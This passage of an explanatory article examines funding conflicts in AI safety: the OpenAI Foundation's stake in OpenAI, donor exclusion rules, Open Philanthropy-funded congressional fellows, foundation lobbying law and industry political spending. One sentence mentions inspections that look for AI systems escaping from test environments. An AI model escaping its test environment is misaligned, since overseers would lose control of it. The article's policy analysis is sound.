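The Astralis Foundation tries to avoid that temptation as well. Manifund reports that it accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. The rule is easy to check, but because it classifies donors by employer, it seems to allow donations from an early Anthropic investor who never worked there, even one with far more at stake than a junior engineer at the company. It also excludes much of the field's expected new money, which belongs to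 Anthropic's founders and staff. The field would lose most of that money if every funder adopted the rule, but if a few did, groups that want to investigate Anthropic would have somewhere else to apply.

None of these safeguards prevents a funder from punishing speech it dislikes. Applicants may have feared such punishment when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew John Wentworth's recommendation.

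Donors sometimes fund scrutiny of companies in which they have an interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, to look for dangers such as systems escaping from test environments. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, will contribute at least $5 million. The inspections could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its rivals, so in this case his concern about the technology seems to outweigh his interest in the company.

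### A safety funder that controls an AI company

None of the four safeguards fits the OpenAI Foundation well. The foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company, owns about 26 percent of it, and plans to fund outside research on the safety of AI models. Selling its shares would reduce the financial conflict but could weaken its control of the company, which this unusual structure is meant to preserve. It also can't recuse itself from OpenAI's affairs, because governing OpenAI is part of its job.

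The company and the foundation also share leaders, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, is a committee of the foundation's board, and Christiano has joined it. The same nonprofit therefore oversees the company's safety, pays outsiders to study AI safety, and becomes richer when the company does well.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025. At that valuation, a 1 percent fall would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, about five times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026. A grantee who found a serious flaw in OpenAI's newest model could easily cause a fall that large.

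Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the foundation is also legally required to serve its charitable mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured rights to regular meetings and advance notice of certain changes. Christiano's appointment is mildly encouraging, since he has spent years arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But the foundation chose him and wrote the announcement praising his independence, so a better test will be whether it supports him in a costly dispute.

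A team developing better masks has little reason to fear the foundation's interest in OpenAI, but a team testing the company's models does have reason to. The foundation could reassure the testing team by paying for several years in advance or by letting an outside body choose the grants, as OpenAI did when it contributed to the British government's Alignment Project. Publishing its grants would also let outsiders see how much goes to critics of the company.

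### Fellows in government offices

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and trains people for technology policy jobs. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also suspected that this would benefit AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

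Horizon replied that it doesn't promote particular policies or tell fellows what to advocate. Even if that is true, the funder can affect policy through the choice of fellows. A fellow who already believes that engineered pandemics are the greatest danger doesn't need to be told to mention them in a memo. However, Congress has few staff with technical training, and an office that accepts a fellow can ignore the fellow's advice.

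The article showed that one donor paid for a noticeable share of Washington's young AI specialists, but not that any fellow changed a bill on the donor's behalf. Testing that would require comparing what similar offices did with and without fellows, which would be hard because offices already interested in AI are the most likely to ask for one.

Privately funded fellowships in Congress are not new. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more obvious financial interest in the laws under discussion than Moskovitz did. Both programs would be easier to defend if every office published who paid its fellows and what they worked on.

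### What foundations may pay for

US law limits lobbying by foundations but leaves them plenty of ways to influence policy. Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation such as Good Ventures owes a tax on money it spends trying to influence legislation or the outcome of a particular election. The lobbying rule covers only legislation, so a foundation may try to persuade an agency to change a regulation. It may also publish nonpartisan research that reaches a conclusion about a bill, if it presents the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators.

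A foundation can also support public charities that lobby. Treasury regulations allow it to give general support, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A grant for a specific project can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $1 million project and expects to spend $200,000 of that on lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

This makes general support politically valuable, because the recipient can spend some of it on lobbying within its own legal limits. Rich individuals have more freedom than their foundations and can finance advocacy organizations that lobby without those limits, as well as committees that campaign in elections. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to influence AI companies through research, policy advocacy "and even lobbying". Coefficient has also hired Caleb Watney as its first managing director of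 public policy, according to the forum page *Coefficient Giving*.

### Attacks on the funders, and the industry's own spending

Political attacks on safety advocates have grown since the Politico article. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulations that would benefit it. That year OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, demanding information about their funding. One was Encode, which had supported a California AI safety law. OpenAI said the subpoenas were related to its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

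Funders are also attacked over grants unrelated to AI. In 2026 Fox News criticized Coefficient for roughly $130 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform, including grants to groups that wanted to cut police budgets. Coefficient replied that it had stopped making such grants in 2021. Its support for conservatives had included $612,000 to the American Conservative Union, and it also pointed to a bipartisan reform that Trump signed in 2018. A research group that depends on Coefficient may therefore have to answer for grants made before the group existed, on a subject it has never worked on. A group with several funders can reply that no single one speaks for it.

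Defenders of the philanthropists reply that the AI industry spends heavily on the same debates and has more to gain. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favor what it regards as excessive regulation. Meta launched its own committees for state elections the following month. It spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that figure covers every issue it lobbied on.

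AI companies don't all want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation was about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding. It also came from a company, so if it counts as support for safety, the safety side has a financial interest too.

Corporate influence is a good argument against the claim that philanthropists have bought control of AI policy. Companies can match philanthropists in elections and lobbying, and they also have products that legislators want for their districts and technical information that nobody else can see. It is a weaker answer to complaints about secrecy, because an undisclosed connection can mislead a legislator no matter who else is spending. Spending totals also don't show who has more influence. A $200,000 report that a committee's staff trust may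 affect a law more than $5 million of advertising, and nobody has found a convincing way to compare them.

### More money for the same few groups

New donations could expand AI safety's political work without making it more varied. Leicht argues that the few safety organizations in Washington with experienced political staff mostly use the same tactics. His example is a draft bill of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have prevented states from enforcing many of their own AI laws.

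Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the groups expected a better deal later, and they had allies, such as unions and child safety campaigners, who would never have given up state laws. He thinks that was a reasonable bet for any one organization, but he objects that hardly anyone with money made the opposite bet, so a legislator who wanted strict safety rules and would compromise on state laws had few allies.

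Leicht admits that he liked the draft bill, and a reader who thinks it was a bad deal will see the same events as a success for disciplined advocacy. But whatever the bill's merits, he fears that visible funding of a few groups will provoke opponents and make the whole subject toxic. He writes that heavy spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

He wants donors to build organizations that can work with both parties and with people who disagree about how to regulate AI. That would spread the political risk, but the donors would have to fund groups that sometimes oppose one another. Good Ventures has turned down some conservative AI policy groups, so part of that work will need other donors. Many of the most likely donors hold Anthropic shares, and they would be funding campaigns over laws that affect the value of those shares.
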